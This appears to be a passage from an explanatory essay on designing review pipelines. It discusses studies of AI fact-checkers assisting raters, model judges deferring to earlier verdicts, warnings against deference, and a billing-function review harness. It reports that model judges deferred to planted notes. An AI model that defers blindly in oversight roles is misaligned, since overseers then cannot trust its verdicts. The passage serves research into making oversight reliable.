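People seem to gain more from criticising criticism. Wen and colleagues gave the same kinds of task to 32 graduates. In school mathematics, people answering alone were right 66.3% of the time. Those who compared two answers reached 82.5%, those who also compared two criticisms (the second level) reached 90.6%, and those who added a third level reached 93.8%. A majority vote over five separate answers, which took about as much work as the second level, reached 81.8%. In an English reading test, however, people at the second level scored no better than a vote over criticisms.

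When the answers and criticisms came from models, the third level lowered people's accuracy in three of four combinations of model and test. With 64 questions in each test, these small drops may be due to chance, but they don't support adding levels indefinitely.

These people saw two earlier verdicts at each level, along with the reasoning. This need not contradict the case for withholding verdicts, because the two could disagree, and a disagreement shows a reviewer where to look. A single approval instead suggests that there is nothing to find.

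In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what a person should see. Paid raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and different groups got different amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. It judged only 60.5% of these correctly, a lower share than people did without help.

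| What raters saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and selected quotations | Better than unaided (79.3% against 71.3%) | No significant change (64.0% against 61.5%) |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Much better (86%) | Significantly worse |
| Two opposing arguments with verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the quotations raised accuracy significantly overall. The full explanation helped most when it was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so the two effects cancelled out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same danger, that a rater given the answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer and so contribute nothing.

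In the best arrangement, the harness accepted the fact-checker's high-confidence verdicts and sent only the remaining cases to several people, who saw the quotations and voted. This reached 91.3% over the whole set, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone and 89.3% when people had no help.

In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped. Showing the fact-checker's full output with its confidence made people significantly less accurate than when they worked alone. A company that tests its reviewers once and then keeps the same display could therefore end up making them less accurate.

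Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less blindly on AI advice when they had to make their own decision first, though they did not test a delayed verdict themselves. Medicine and forensic science also have procedures in which people record their own judgement first. In independent double reading, used in some breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read the scan without knowing each other's opinion, and a discussion or a third reader settles disagreements. In sequential unmasking, a forensic examiner records the features of a fingerprint or other trace from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner can change the record afterwards, but the change is visible.

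### What withholding costs

An earlier verdict is sometimes right, and a reviewer who never sees it can't learn from it. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, the note always contradicted the judge, so it was right whenever the judge had been wrong, and it led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to correct 30% of those errors. In about a third of the corrections, the judge made a useful check it had skipped earlier. In most of the others, it deferred to the note, which happened to be right.

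A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12%. Whether to show an earlier verdict therefore depends on how often it is right. Suppose the second reviewer is right 80% of the time when working alone, the two reviewers err independently, and an earlier verdict affects the second reviewer only when they disagree with it.

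| Accuracy of the earlier verdict | Withheld | Shown | Shown with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.0% | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| 70% | 80.0% | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 81.8% |

Showing the second reviewer the earlier verdict helps when the earlier reviewer is good. But in the last row, the earlier verdict alone would be right 90% of the time, so the second reviewer mostly makes the result worse. It is more useful to know where two separately recorded verdicts disagree, which is possible only if the second reviewer judges before seeing the earlier verdict.

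Warnings also don't work reliably across tasks. On the marketing messages, seeing a wrong label made GPT-4.1 less accurate on average, and a warning removed that average loss. In a scoring task, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that the same kind of warning did not reduce the effect of the earlier score, and asking for step-by-step analysis increased it.

Independent work also takes extra time. Song's two fresh reviews repeated each other far more than the rounds that shared questions and answers did. When people do the reviewing, the repeated work may cost more than all the model calls, so it makes sense to reserve full double review for decisions that are hard to reverse.

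### Rearranging the billing pipeline

The easiest change is to record each reviewer's own judgment before showing them anyone else's. The harness gives the second reviewer the code and the billing requirements, saves its list, and only then compares it with the first reviewer's. The engineer can do the same on a smaller scale by writing down which dates seem risky before opening the summary. The best evidence for this order comes from studies of people. For models, the evidence is that seeing earlier verdicts harms later judgments. The experiments above did not test a judge that commits first and reads the other verdict later.

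The harness should pass on evidence. The engineer should receive the input (31 January 2026), the result (3 March) and the requirement (the result must fall in February), rather than "two reviewers confirmed a problem with short months". If no one has run the function yet, the harness can pass on the suspicion as a question to check. Chaughule and colleagues' audit adds that whoever runs the function should not know which result the first reviewer expected.

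Using different reviewers helps only to the extent that they miss different errors, which the company can measure with errors it has planted or found later. The overlap between the errors they find is a poor substitute. In Song's first run, one model found 56 errors and the other found 64, with 35 in common, so they found 85 between them. The formula ecologists use to estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches would put the total at 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors, so 17 missed by both, but they had actually missed 65. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes independent catches, and the models tended to miss the same errors.

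Tests with planted errors can overestimate how well reviewers perform. Khullar and colleagues found that reviewers that do well on fixed examples can be much more lenient towards work they have just produced. The test should therefore include new work from the same pipeline, with outcomes that become known later. Inserting a false approval or a false objection into some of these cases would also show how often each stage accepts each kind of error.

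The harness should stop after a round that adds no confirmed errors, meaning errors supported by a failed test or another outside check. Waiting for a round with no reports could go on indefinitely, since a reviewer can keep producing false ones. For the billing function, one round might find a failure at the end of January, the next might find one in leap years, and a third might produce only complaints about variable names. The company can stop after that third round. It should store the two confirmed failures as the training example and leave out any approvals that no test supports.
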